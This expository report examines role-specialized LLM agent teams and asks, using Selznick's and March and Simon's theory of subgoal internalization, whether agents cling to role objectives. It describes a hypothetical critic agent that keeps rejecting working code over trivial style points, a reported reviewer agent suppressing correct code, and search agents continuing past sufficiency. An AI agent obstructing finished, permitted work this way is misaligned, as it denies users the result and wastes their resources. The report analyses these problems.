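# Delegation, specialization and commitment to subgoals in role-specialized AI agent systems

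## Role-specialized agent systems and the question asked of them

A role-specialized agent system is a group of programs, each running on a large language model, that take different roles in a shared task. One plans, another carries out the plan, and others test or criticize the result. The idea comes from human workplaces, especially software companies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two early research systems of this kind, both published in 2024. MetaGPT used prompts based on a software firm's standard procedures to create a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a tester, who passed documents from one to the next. In ChatDev, a virtual software company, pairs of agents worked through design, coding and testing by conversation. The AI company Anthropic has since used a planner, a generator and an evaluator to build whole applications in sessions lasting several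 hours.

People who work in departments tend to grow attached to their own department's aims, sometimes at the expense of the organization. It is much less clear whether this happens among AI agents, which may have little more than a role description to guide them.

### From language model to agent

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues a given text. On its own it answers once and stops. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives a similarly short definition.

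In each round of the loop, a surrounding program sends the model a text with instructions, a task and a list of tools. If the model's reply contains a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), the tools for coding agents include ones for reading and writing files, executing commands, running tests and consulting documentation.

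The growing text is the agent's context, and the agent can draw only on this text and what the model learned in training. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, therefore treat an agent as a wrapper that combines a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) and a set of tools.

### Roles and role prompts

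A role prompt is text that tells an agent what its role is and what that role should do. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for the company's programming tool Claude Code, gives a full example for a code reviewer. The prompt first describes the agent as "a senior code reviewer ensuring high standards of code quality and security". It then instructs the agent to list the recent changes, focus on the files they touch and begin at once. A checklist follows, with items such as clear names, no duplicated code, no exposed passwords or keys, and good test coverage. Finally, the prompt has the agent sort its remarks into critical issues, warnings and suggestions. Nearly every line is about things to find, and the answer format has no heading for code that needs no change, though the agent can still write that it found nothing.

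Each role also has its own tools. The reviewer on that page has no editing tool, while the debugger, whose job includes fixing bugs, has one.

In a survey, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) sort the roles in current systems into five general kinds. A leader splits up the task and settles conflicts. Workers do the searching, coding and tool use, and critics check what the workers produce. A memory keeper maintains records from one task to the next, and a communication facilitator controls the format and volume of messages between agents. Systems built for particular trades add their own roles. Software systems have architects, developers, reviewers and release managers, and a simulated law firm has a receptionist, several lawyers, a secretary and a boss who evaluates the consultation.

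### How an orchestrator passes on work

The lead agent, usually called the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Each agent that receives a part is a subagent. In Anthropic's research system, which answers questions by searching the web, the orchestrator reads the user's question, makes a plan and starts several subagents at once. It sends each one a message with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the assignment. The subagents search and report back, and the orchestrator either starts more of them or moves on to the answer.

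A subagent depends heavily on the message the orchestrator sends it. In Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with its role prompt, that message, the project's standing instructions and a few details of the working environment. It does not see the user's conversation so far or the files the orchestrator has already read. The orchestrator, in turn, receives only a summary of the subagent's work, without its searches and false starts. Anthropic's engineers at first let the orchestrator send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

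Builders put up with this overhead because it keeps each context short, limits what any one agent can damage and lets cheaper models take the easy parts. Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForge*, a system for repairing faults in software, give a condition for when the division pays. Let p be the probability that a single agent fails when it does everything, and p₁ to pₙ the probabilities that each of n specialists fails at its own stage. The chain of specialists is better only if

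(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) > 1 − p.

If four specialists work in sequence and each fails 10 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 66 percent of the time. That is better than a single agent with a 60 percent success rate but worse than one with a 70 percent rate. This estimate ignores retries and assumes that failures are independent, so it is at best a rough guide. By this estimate, though, a narrow role must make an agent much more reliable to be worthwhile.

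### A software team of four

AgentForge has five roles under an orchestrator. Folding its debugger into the coder leaves a team small enough to follow by hand.

| Agent | Reads | Writes | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | the user's request and the relevant files | a list of steps, with a role for each | the list is complete |
| Coder | one step and the file it concerns; for a repair, the error output | the changed lines of code | the change is ready |
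| Tester | the new code and the description of the step | test cases, which the orchestrator runs in a sealed-off environment | the test cases are ready |
| Critic | the original request, the code and the test output | PASS, or FAIL with a list of changes | the verdict is complete |

Suppose a user reports that a booking program refuses 29 February 2028. The planner finds the file with the date rules and writes a plan to correct the leap-year rule and then test it. The coder rewrites one line so that every year divisible by four counts as a leap year. The tester writes three tests to check that the program accepts 29 February in 2028 and refuses it in 2027 and 2100, since a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The 2100 test fails. The orchestrator sends the error output to the coder, the coder corrects the rule, and all three tests pass. The critic compares the result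 with the user's report and writes PASS.

Each agent stops once it has produced its piece, so the run as a whole needs its own stopping rule. In AgentForge, the orchestrator allows three repair attempts and then moves on, and the system reports failure if the critic's final verdict is FAIL. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a team of an architect, a coder, a tester and a reviewer either ships the code after the review or starts another round. The four-role team in this report follows the second rule, so its critic can keep a task open.

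The four roles often run on a single model. Kumar and colleagues write every call as LLM(π, x), where π is the role prompt and x is the material for that step, and they use the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout. For example, their tester is LLM(π_test, code and step) and their critic is LLM(π_crit, request and results). Claude Code likewise runs a subagent on the main conversation's model by default. Other systems mix models. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, Claude Opus 4 directed subagents that ran on the lighter Claude Sonnet 4. *ExecuGraph* (Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, 2026), which describes a code-writing system with six roles, pairs a general model for planning with a code-specialized one for writing the program.

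Subagents are also usually short-lived. In Claude Code, every new call starts a new instance with a fresh context, and the instance usually does nothing more once its task is over. However, the orchestrator can resume an old subagent with its history intact, and a user can give a role a folder of notes for later instances to read. Without either of these, a critic that is called again has no record of its earlier objections.

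### System goal and role objective

The system goal is the result that the whole agent system is meant to produce. For the team above, the goal is to give the user the booking program they asked for, with leap days handled correctly. A role objective is the narrower result that one role is instructed to produce. The critic's objective, for example, is to find faults.

The critic's objective and the user's interests usually agree. If the tester had overlooked the year 2100 and the critic had noticed, the critic's objection would have served both.

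Following the role prompt stops serving the user once the work is finished. For example, a critic might write FAIL because a variable has an unclear name, even though all the tests pass and the program treats every date correctly. The coder renames the variable. The critic then asks for a comment explaining the rule, then for a shorter comment, then for the function to be split in two. Each request fits the role prompt, and some may even improve the code. But the user still has no fix, each round costs money, and each edit could break a rule that worked.

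While developing ExecuGraph, Deekshith and colleagues found that a reviewer agent that was confident and wrong had suppressed correct code. They made the reviewer's remarks advisory, so that only the result of running the code in the evaluator determines whether it is acceptable. Misjudgement is enough to explain the episode, so it is not evidence that the reviewer was attached to its role. Agents in other roles can also overdo their part. Anthropic's engineers saw search agents continue searching when they already had sufficient results.

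### The claim from sociology

The sociologist Philip Selznick described a loop in human organizations that is relevant to role-specialized agent systems. An organization that delegates work creates specialized subunits, such as departments, whose members come to value the subunit's subgoals as ends in themselves. The resulting conflict leads the organization to delegate even more.

Agent builders have borrowed freely from the study of organizations. Chen and colleagues, for example, take nine team roles from Meredith Belbin, five ways of coordinating work from Henry Mintzberg, and a rule that at most one member is accountable for the result, and turn them into settings that software can check. Like an organization chart, these settings specify who does what and who answers for it. Selznick's claim is about what happens to people after they have worked in an organization for a while, and copying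 the chart does not necessarily reproduce that effect.

The question is whether role-prompted agents show a comparable commitment, that is, whether they keep serving the role objective when they know this harms the system goal and are free to do otherwise. The critic that objected to variable names might be an example. It might equally be following its prompt literally, not know that the user is waiting, or be bad at judging code. The orchestrator cannot tell which from the critic's output, because it receives only the word FAIL and a list in every case.

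A builder has to tell these causes apart because they need different repairs. An over-literal critic should improve with a line in the prompt about when to stop, an uninformed one with more context, and one with poor judgement with a test run. If an agent held to its role in full knowledge of the harm, those measures would probably fall short, and the builder might have to remove its veto or change how the model is trained. The obvious alternative is to put a supervisor agent over the agents that disagree, which is also the last step of Selznick's loop. This costs money, since providers bill by the token, a fragment of text, and Anthropic estimated in 2025 that its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

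Users of such a system have less information than its builder, since they typically see the final result and little of the argument that led to it. A critic's verdict is a poor guide to the quality of the code if the critic rejects good work because it insists on finding faults, or approves bad work because it drops its role at the first push-back.

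## Selznick's account of delegation and subunit goals

Selznick developed his account in the 1940s, when Max Weber's theory of bureaucracy was still the leading one. Weber, a German sociologist of the early twentieth century, described an organization in which trained experts have fixed duties, work under a hierarchy and follow written rules in most situations. According to *Organizations*, an encyclopedia article by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, Weber expected this combination to achieve the highest degree of efficiency.

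American sociologists then began to ask how such an organization might undermine its own goals. Robert Merton, who taught Selznick at Columbia University, argued in 1940 that officials under strict discipline come to treat procedures as ends in themselves and then fail to adapt when a case does not fit them. Selznick looked at a different part of Weber's theory, the reliance on specialists. The French sociologist Michel Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, described the result as a vicious circle.

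Crozier took this scheme from the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon. In their own book, also called *Organizations* (1958), they had reconstructed it from Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of a US government agency. The diagram is theirs and is much neater than Selznick's own account.

### The loop, step by step

Written out in a line, March and Simon's version runs as follows:

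1. The people at the top of an organization want more control over what it does.
2. To get it, they delegate authority to people lower down.
3. Those people spend their time on a small set of problems and become more competent at them.
4. The organization divides into departments, and the departments' interests diverge. March and Simon call this a "bifurcation of interests".
5. Members come to value their own department's subgoals for themselves (subgoal internalization).
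6. The departments come into conflict, for example over budgets or policy.
7. Everyday decisions depend more on the contest between departments and less on what the organization set out to do.
8. The organization falls further short of its goals, and its leaders respond by delegating more, which takes them back to step 2.

Step 3 is the result the leaders wanted. A person who handles only soil problems gets better at them. But this training also makes them harder to replace, so specialists tend to stay where they are, and their department's aims drift further from those of other departments. Members also have personal reasons to care about the department, since their jobs and promotions depend on its survival and growth.

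The numbered list does not show some branches. In March and Simon's account, conflict comes directly from diverging interests, so two departments can fight over a budget even if nobody in either one values the subgoal for itself. The conflict then strengthens internalization indirectly. Each department tries to win by showing that the organization's official doctrine calls for its policy, and members who keep making this case become more attached to the policy. Daily decisions have a similar effect. When a department judges a case by its own standard, it sets a precedent for later cases, and applying the standard eventually becomes a habit.

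Conflict is therefore weak evidence of commitment, among people or AI agents. A coder agent and a critic agent can disagree for many rounds even if both would abandon their role objectives once they knew the harm that pursuing them caused.

### Why success and failure both lead to more delegation

March and Simon found it surprising that, in the model, both the good and the bad effects of delegation lead to more delegation. Specialists become more competent, which brings the organization closer to its goals, but departments also quarrel, which takes it further away. If a new soil department does well, management has a reason to set up another department like it. If the soil and forestry departments block each other, management may delegate the disputed matter to someone else.

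According to March and Simon, the managers in the model don't learn from the quarrels because they think of the organization as a machine. They see dividing the work further and assigning each part as the correct response to a shortfall, and the model includes no other remedy. Real managers can also merge two departments, return a decision to top management, rotate staff or change the goals.

This feature also makes the model hard to test. If delegation grows after both good and bad results, researchers cannot tell from its growth alone whether conflict contributed. They would need some record of why managers created each new department.

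The diagram also shows only the direction of each effect, and the size matters a great deal. Suppose that every new department causes enough trouble for managers to create, on average, r more departments. One new department then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

departments. If r is 0.5, the total approaches two and the growth dies out. If r is 1 or more, the growth never stops. Most organizations do not split into departments without end, so either r is usually below 1 or something else holds the loop back. March and Simon's diagram gives no value for r, but it does include two conditions that can weaken the loop.

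### Shared goals and operational goals

How much conflict between departments distorts decisions depends partly on how far members have internalized the goals of the whole organization. The distortion is greatest when they care little about these goals. A forester and an agronomist who both care about the valley where they work may still disagree over how to use a hillside, but each has a reason to give way when the other has the better case.

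The other condition is how operational the organization's goals are, meaning how well people can observe and test whether the organization is achieving them. A target of a million kilowatt-hours this year is operational because a meter can measure the result. March and Simon's example of a goal that is not operational is promoting the general welfare. No one can check directly whether a particular action promotes it, so officials judge their actions by subgoals, such as better roads or fewer floods. Departments rely more on their own subgoals when the overall goal is vaguer.

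March and Simon add that when people share a goal and can test actions against it, they settle disagreements mostly by working out which option does better. If either condition is missing, they bargain.

An organization can meet one of these conditions without the other. An agronomist might care deeply about the valley's welfare and still favor fertilizer every time, because he can count the sacks farmers use but cannot measure welfare. He would probably change his mind if someone gave him a good measure. Another agronomist might see from the figures that the fertilizer money would do more good elsewhere and still defend spending it on fertilizer. Only the second agronomist is committed to the subgoal in the sense that matters for AI agents.

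Software teams are in a fairly good position here. The booking program's leap-day rule is operational because a test can check it. The clarity of its code is much less operational, so the critic can keep objecting to it.

### The 1943 article

Selznick first stated the idea in "An Approach to a Theory of Bureaucracy" (1943), an article in the *American Sociological Review*. He argued that every organization develops an informal structure alongside its official one, and that its goals change through this informal structure. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, a thesis on his theory, describes informal structure as the patterns that people develop when they face persistent problems that the official system does not provide for. An organization chart assigns each person a narrow role, but the rest of their personality also affects how they behave at work.

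The article then argues that anyone who wants to achieve more than one person can must delegate to others. The person who started the effort still has the original problem to solve, but the official who acts on that person's behalf has different problems. These mostly concern his own position, because he has to run the office and keep his standing in it. They take up more and more of his time and thought until, in practice, they replace the organization's professed goal.

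In this version, the interests of the person who delegates diverge from those of the person who receives the task, whereas in March and Simon's version, the interests of departments diverge from each other. The 1943 argument could therefore apply to a single critic under one orchestrator, while the 1958 loop requires at least two subunits in conflict.

Selznick's 1943 argument also applies to an official who cares only about his position, not his subgoal. A subagent that exists for one task has no career to protect or office to run, so it is hard to see what would correspond to this motive.

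### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop the basin of the Tennessee River, a poor region of the American South. The agency built dams for electricity and navigation. It also took over a First World War munitions plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and used it to develop and make fertilizer.

Three directors ran the agency. According to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*, the law gave them equal authority, but President Roosevelt and the first director, Arthur Morgan, both seem to have expected Arthur Morgan to oversee two specialists. One of the other directors, Harcourt Morgan (no relation), was president of the University of Tennessee and had been its dean of agriculture. He took charge of the farm program.

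Harcourt Morgan delegated most of that program to the valley states' land-grant colleges, which are public colleges founded with federal grants of land that teach agriculture, among other subjects. Each had an extension service, whose county agents advised farmers. The TVA supplied phosphate fertilizer and paid for extra staff. The colleges and their county agents organized demonstration farms, where farmers tried the fertilizer and their neighbors could see the results. A department inside the TVA oversaw the arrangement, and many of its staff came from the same colleges and extension services.

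The colleges thought well of the partnership. Ball's *Study of the work of the land-grant colleges in the Tennessee Valley* presents their own appraisal, which covers the "mutual advantages" of cooperation between federal and state bodies. The arrangement also lasted. *TVA Helps Heal Farms and Forests*, a later magazine article, describes two widespread TVA programs to teach farmers about fertilizer, both guided by the agricultural colleges.

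Selznick studied the TVA firsthand in the early 1940s and described what he saw as co-optation. An organization co-opts outsiders when it brings them into its leadership or policymaking to ward off a threat to its stability or existence. The TVA faced such threats from private power companies and many politicians, who wanted to be rid of it. In *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, Besharov and Khurana (2012) write that co-optation won the agency the support of powerful groups, both locally and in national politics, and that this support kept it alive long enough to build up its main business, electric power.

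In return, the agricultural staff came to defend the colleges and the farmers the colleges served. Selznick reported that the staff wanted federal farm programs to reach the valley only through the colleges. They therefore resisted the Soil Conservation Service, a federal agency that dealt with farmers directly, and kept their distance from the Farm Security Administration, which helped tenants and other poor farmers.

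Land was another point of dispute. At first the TVA bought wide strips around its reservoirs to protect the soil and keep the shore open to the public. The agricultural staff objected to public ownership of land that farmers could use, and the agency moved toward buying as little as it could.

The TVA's official doctrine gave the staff a justification. It held that a federal agency should work through the institutions of the region, at the "grass roots", and the colleges were such institutions. This is an example of March and Simon's point about ideology, since a department presented its own interest as the organization's principle.

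According to Besharov and Khurana, the TVA ended up defending a relatively prosperous group of farmers and opposing conservation policies that it was meant to promote. It also made enemies among other New Deal agencies that might have been its allies. The TVA still practiced conservation, though, buying large areas of steep land to protect its reservoirs and replanting the bare parts with trees.

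The case shows the loop's delegation, specialized staff, diverging interests and distorted decisions, but subgoal internalization is harder to establish. Harcourt Morgan and many of his staff had spent their careers in the colleges, so they were probably committed to the subgoal before the TVA hired them, and their work in the department need not have created it.

The TVA story also offers little support for the last step. Crozier points out that Selznick's most original ideas are about how an organization keeps its internal troubles within limits. The TVA did this by giving its opponents and its own experts a share in decisions, and by spreading a common ideology that secured a minimum of loyalty at every level. Neither is the same as creating ever more specialized departments. Separate evidence is needed on whether conflict leads to more specialization in agent systems.

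### Criticism and replies

Some critics found the TVA study too gloomy. In 1955 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner complained that writers on bureaucracy, including Selznick, kept insisting that bureaucracy was inevitable instead of explaining how to reduce it. Crozier reads Selznick more generously, as someone who took bureaucratic pressures for granted and asked how people partly control them.

Selznick's later work fits Crozier's reading. According to Besharov and Khurana, Selznick argued in *Leadership in Administration* (1957) that leaders can unite diverse groups around shared values and a common purpose if they also build that purpose into the organization's structure and practices. In March and Simon's terms, such leaders get members to internalize the goals of the whole organization.

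Subunits with their own aims can also benefit an organization. Blau and colleagues recall Robert Michels's "iron law" that unions and parties always end up under the control of their officials. The International Typographical Union was an exception. It had two competing parties, strong local branches and many semi-independent clubs, which gave members a base for opposing the leadership. A builder who wants a critic agent to catch the coder's mistakes is relying on similar independence, so some divergence between roles is desirable.

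Others accused Selznick of reification, meaning that he treated an organization as if it were a living thing with needs and a character. Betz grants that critics can find ample evidence for this, but thinks it does real damage only when it keeps people from asking clear questions. It arguably does so in the TVA case, because the statement that "the agency" came to defend prosperous farmers leaves unclear who in the agency did so and whether they had ever wanted anything else.

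Colignon's *Power Plays* explains the TVA's early development through political conflict. In this account, the Depression, New Deal politics, the promise of electricity and competing ideologies interacted with the maneuvers of a network of policymakers. If that is right, the bargain with the colleges may have resulted more from the political conflict around the agency than from the effects of delegation on people. Selznick could accept part of this, because he also stressed outside pressure. But Colignon's account makes the TVA weaker evidence for a general loop, since a department in a calmer setting might behave quite differently.

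Even without this objection, the loop's causal claims would be weakly supported. A study of one agency can show that the sequence is possible, but not that each step usually causes the next or how often the sequence stops halfway. March and Simon could fairly reply that they offered their models as propositions for others to test, and early experiments on what managers notice did examine one of the links. The loop as a whole is still a hypothesis.

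Crozier raised a deeper objection, that Merton, Selznick and Gouldner all relied on a theory in which feelings and group ties drive behavior. He thought that members of an organization also act independently and pursue their own strategies, and that Selznick treated power mainly as a way to contain trouble when it was also a source of trouble.

Economists later developed this line of thought, which Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, traces to March's 1963 work with Richard Cyert. Cyert and March held that only individuals, not collectivities, have goals. They saw a firm as a coalition whose members never fully resolve their conflicts, with the executive as a kind of political broker. This complicates the 1958 loop, which measures failure by the gap between the organization's goals and its achievements. The TVA's directors disagreed about what the agency was for,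 so the size of the failure depends on which director's view is used. An agent system is simpler in this respect because its builder or user states the system goal.

Oliver Williamson, another economist, used the phrase "subgoal pursuit" in 1975 to describe managers who manipulate the organization to promote their own interests, often by distorting the information they pass on. This is quite unlike Selznick's idea, because these managers do not need to value the subgoal at all. If their pay and prospects came to depend on a different result, they would probably switch to it fairly quickly, whereas people who had internalized the subgoal would change more slowly. As long as the incentives stay the same, both kinds of manager produce the same slanted reports.

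Two departments can also work against each other without attachment or self-interest, because each acts on what it knows. Gibbons distinguishes March's concern with conflicts of interest from Simon's concern with bounded rationality, the limits on what people can know and work out. Economists model these limits with team theory, in which all members want exactly the same result but each has only part of the information, and getting or sharing more takes resources.

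Leaders can respond to conflicting subunit goals without delegating more. Gibbons describes a 2015 model by Michael Powell in which members of an organization spend effort on influencing whoever holds control. Leaders can reduce this wasted effort by limiting the flow of information or their own freedom to respond to it. In Powell's model, some red tape is therefore a deliberate defense against lobbying by subunits, and leaders can adopt it without creating new departments.

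## Why members of a department adopt its goals

In March and Simon's loop, members of a department come to value its subgoal for its own sake. At least five processes could bring this about, or make people behave as if it had: narrowed attention, filtered information from colleagues, social identification, rewards and careers, and precedent. These processes often occur together but call for different remedies.

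Suppose a chair factory wants to sell sound chairs at a profit, and its inspection department's subgoal is to find defects. After some years, an inspector rejects chairs for scratches that no customer would notice, even though the factory is losing orders because of late deliveries. Any of the five processes could explain this.

### Narrowed attention

Nobody can attend to everything that bears on a decision. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, credit Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) with the idea that the limits of rational decision-making come largely from this limited attention. Organizations deal with the problem by directing each person's attention to a few matters.

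The inspector's job is to check one chair after another against a list of defects. With practice he gets quicker at spotting hairline cracks. He also stops noticing things his work doesn't require him to notice, such as the stack of unfilled orders by the door. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in a chapter on how executives perceive their surroundings, describe both effects. As people grow familiar with a field, they become more sensitive to small changes in it, but they stop noticing much of what they used to notice.

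None of this has to change his values. He may want the factory to prosper as much as he ever did, but think mostly about defects. If so, he should relent once someone shows him how the delays hurt the factory. A few months in the delivery office might also help, though he would probably still be quick to notice cracks.

### Twenty-three executives and a steel company

DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested this idea in 1958 on 23 middle managers from one large manufacturing firm, who were attending a company training course. In earlier sessions, the instructor had reminded them to think like a top executive. The managers read a long case about a steel company, with many facts and little evaluation. Before any discussion, each wrote down the problem that a new president of the company should deal with first.

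*I'll See It When I Believe It*, a book chapter that retells the study, reports that the group had six managers from sales, five from production, four from accounting and eight from other areas. Of the sales managers, 83 percent (five of six) put sales first, compared with 29 percent (five of 17) of the rest. Most of the production managers named the steel company's internal organization instead.

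The managers had little reason to argue for their own departments, since they did not work for the steel company and their answers affected no one's budget. Dearborn and Simon concluded that departmental work had trained the managers to notice some things and overlook others, and that they kept doing so even when they tried to take a company-wide view.

The sample is very small, though. If departments made no difference, there would still be about a 3.5 percent chance that five or more of the six sales managers would be among the ten people who chose sales. If one fewer sales manager had chosen sales, that figure would be about 13 percent. People who find selling interesting may also choose careers in sales, in which case the department did not create the difference. Because each manager could give only one answer, a production manager may have seen the sales problem but ranked it second.

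Thirty years later, James Walsh extended the test in *Selectivity and Selective Perception* (1988). He recorded managers' entire work histories and how they organized their ideas about business (their belief structures), and compared both with three measures of how they handled information in a loosely defined decision problem. The managers were much less simple-minded than the 1958 result had led people to expect. *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (Waller, Huber and Glick, 1995), a field study, found that top executives' work experience had no effect on which changes they perceived in their organizations' environments. This finding covers only changes outside the organization, so experience may still affect what executives notice inside it.

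Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's to find out why their results differed. They attributed the difference to procedure, because managers perceived more broadly when encouraged to name more problems. The replication did not support the proposal by Walsh and others that work experience affects perception through belief structure. Most of the relationships between experience and perception were negative, so experience in an area more often went with overlooking certain problems than with naming them.

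Together, these studies suggest that the 1958 result is real but shallow. If a manager names sales when allowed one answer, and four other problems as well when allowed five, his department has affected how he ranks problems more than which ones he notices. Asking managers for a longer list would then be an easy remedy.

### Filtered information from colleagues

Even a person with wide interests can judge only by the information he receives. Suppose the chair factory's customers send in 50 complaints about defects and 50 about late delivery, and the mail room forwards the first batch to inspection and the second to sales. If the inspector assumes his mail is a fair sample, he will reasonably conclude that every unhappy customer is unhappy about defects. Talking to his colleagues in inspection won't correct him, because they have read the same letters.

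Starbuck and Milliken point out that organizations discourage staff from reporting what lies outside their duties. On the morning of the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, a crew inspecting the ice on the space shuttle and its launch pad noticed very low temperatures on the solid rocket boosters. The crew did not report them because the boosters were not part of its assignment. Their other example is Facit, a maker of mechanical calculators, whose managers told the salesmen to ask customers about the new electronic models. As the number of customers plummeted, the salesmen presumably asked only those who had stayed, and kept reporting that customers almost unanimously preferred mechanical calculators.

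Filtering changes a person's beliefs, and giving him the missing information should change them back. The inspector could receive copies of all the complaints or sit in on the sales department's weekly meeting. Telling him to look harder would not help, because the missing letters are in another building. If he dismisses what he hears from sales because he has come to distrust that department, filtering alone does not explain his beliefs.

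### Social identification

The organization researchers Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael defined social identification as "the perception of oneness with or belongingness to a group". LibreTexts' *Identity and the Organization Member* explains that this includes experiencing the group's successes and failures, directly or vicariously. An inspector who identifies with his department takes a complaint about slow inspection personally. Identification makes him likely to adopt the department's goals but does not guarantee it, because he could still dislike one of its policies.

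*Simon on Social Identification* (Koumakhov, 2016) quotes Simon's claim that identification with groups is the main mechanism selecting what people in organizations attend to. Identification helps people anticipate one another and coordinate, but it also leads them to copy opinions and conform. People belong to many groups at once, from a circle of friends to a whole society, so the inspector's department competes with other groups for his loyalty.

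Economists had mostly left identity out of their models. Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, put it in, and they begin with the first day at West Point, the US military academy. New cadets strip to their underwear, lose their hair, put on a uniform and repeat a salute and a set sentence until they get both exactly right. Eventually they feel bad about themselves if they fall short of the ideals of an officer. A simplified version of the model gives a member's well-being as

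U = u(y) − e + I − t·|e\* − e|.

Here u(y) is the value of the member's pay, e is effort, and I is the satisfaction of belonging. The group's ideal effort is e\*, and t is the utility the member loses for each unit of effort above or below it. Below e\*, one more unit of effort lowers the member's utility by 1 because effort is unpleasant, and raises it by t because the member is closer to the ideal. If t is greater than 1, the member therefore works up to e\* for no extra pay. Akerlof and Kranton accordingly consider identity the ideal motivator where effort is hard to observe or reward.

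The formula works just as well against an organization. Suppose the inspector's group is his department, and its ideal inspector lets no scratch through. He will then reject scratched chairs without being paid to, even when doing so is somewhat to his disadvantage. He may accept every figure about late deliveries and still feel that passing a scratched chair is beneath him. This is the closest of the five processes to what Selznick meant by internalizing a subgoal.

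To weaken workers' commitment to their department's goals, the factory would have to change the group or its ideal. It could put inspectors and carpenters on the same team, or persuade them to think of themselves first as members of the factory. It is uncertain how well this works. West Point is an example of the process but doesn't test it, because people who apply to a military academy probably already want to become officers.

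### Rewards and careers

Suppose the factory pays the inspector a dollar for every chair he rejects, and each needless rejection costs the factory 20 dollars. He may understand this and still reject chairs needlessly because he wants the money. If the factory drops the bonus, he will probably stop, unless years of rejecting scratched chairs have also made him proud of doing so.

Members on a fixed salary can still have a stake in their department. *Bringing Politics Back In* (Levinthal and Pham, 2024) describes a 1974 study of university departments by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik. The best predictor of a department's power was its share of the university's outside grant and contract money, and powerful departments also obtained large shares of the internal budget. A professor in such a department has good reason to defend the research that brings in the grants, whether or not he thinks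 it is the university's most valuable work.

It is also hard to repair the damage by changing how people are paid. Gibbons quotes Bengt Holmstrom, an economist who worked on incentives for 25 years, as saying that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional and that some firms would do better not to pay for performance at all. If the chair factory switched the bonus to chairs shipped, the inspector would have a reason to pass cracked ones. In *Organizations and Markets*, Simon (1991) objected to the economic theories of his day partly for a related reason. They explained organizations through incentives, opportunism and unequal information, and ignored authority, identification and coordination.

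### Precedent

Last year the inspector rejected a chair for a small scratch. If he passes an identical chair today, someone may ask him why, but no one will question another rejection. After enough of these cases, the department adds a rule against small scratches to its handbook, and new inspectors follow it without knowing how it began.

Precedent is therefore stored partly in people's habits and partly in their files. Limited attention does not fully explain the habits. According to an essay on Simon's 1947 book, *Administrative Behavior*, Simon set aside habit and emotion, which earlier pragmatists had emphasized.

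Levinthal and Pham studied a larger version of the process in a computer simulation. Their simulated company has several divisions, each selling in its own market. Each division searches for policies that suit both its market and the company's strategy. Once a division has adapted to that strategy, it rates the strategy highly and supports keeping it, even where another would serve the division better in the long run. The simulated divisions have no feelings, so a subunit can evidently support an established strategy without being emotionally attached to it.

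The simulation also compares two ways of setting strategy. In one, the most powerful coalition of divisions chooses, and a division's power depends on how much it contributes to profit. In the other, a leader with limited knowledge tries to choose what is best for the company. When the divisions' goals conflict only mildly or moderately, the coalition adapts sooner to a changing market, because a small shift in power can put a new coalition in charge, while the leader waits until the company is badly out of step with the market. When the goals conflict sharply, the ruling coalition becomes entrenched and the advantage disappears. Under this model's assumptions, self-interested departments are therefore not always worse for an organization than a well-meaning leader.

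Breaking a precedent means reopening old decisions. The chair factory could do this by giving every inspection rule an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for keeping it. Replacing the inspector would change little if the new inspector gets the same handbook.

### Limited attention or conflicting interests

In Gibbons's summary, Simon asked why organizations are more rational than their members, while March asked why they are less rational.

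Suppose the chair factory is considering a second range of colors, which would bring in 5 million dollars and add 3 million to production costs. The factory would gain 2 million, but the head of production opposes the plan.

In the simplest version of Simon's reading, the head of production deals with costs all day and hardly thinks about revenue. He wants what the director wants, so seeing the sales figures should change his mind. The factory can prevent the next dispute with joint meetings and fuller reports.

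On March's reading, the manager knows both figures and opposes the plan because his standing depends on low costs. More information won't change his mind, and he supplies some of it himself. He might report that the new colors would cost 6 million when he knows they would cost 3 million. Cyert and March expected this kind of bias, and also expected listeners to correct for it. A director who believes that managers double their estimates will halve this one and get the right figure. But the same director will read an honest estimate of 3 million as 1.5 million, so an honest manager soon learns to exaggerate too.

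March's remedy is a bargain in which members of a coalition receive what Cyert and March called "side payments" in return for their support. These can be money, authority, personal treatment or a say over policy. Cyert and March thought promises about policy were especially important because they help determine what the firm will aim at. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor some fields, such as strategy over finance. The factory's director could offer production a new workshop, or charge the extra costs to the sales department.

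Either remedy can backfire if the diagnosis is wrong. A manager who only lacked the sales figures would have agreed once he saw them, so a side payment teaches him that objecting is profitable. A manager whose interests really conflict with the plan can use a fuller report to build a better case against it.

One way to separate the effects of interest and attention is to give both sides the same information and remove their stakes. Any disagreement that remains cannot come from interest. Dearborn and Simon's experiment came close to this, and some disagreement remained, which supports Simon's explanation. The experiment does not show how much of the disagreement in a working firm, where people have stakes, comes from attention.

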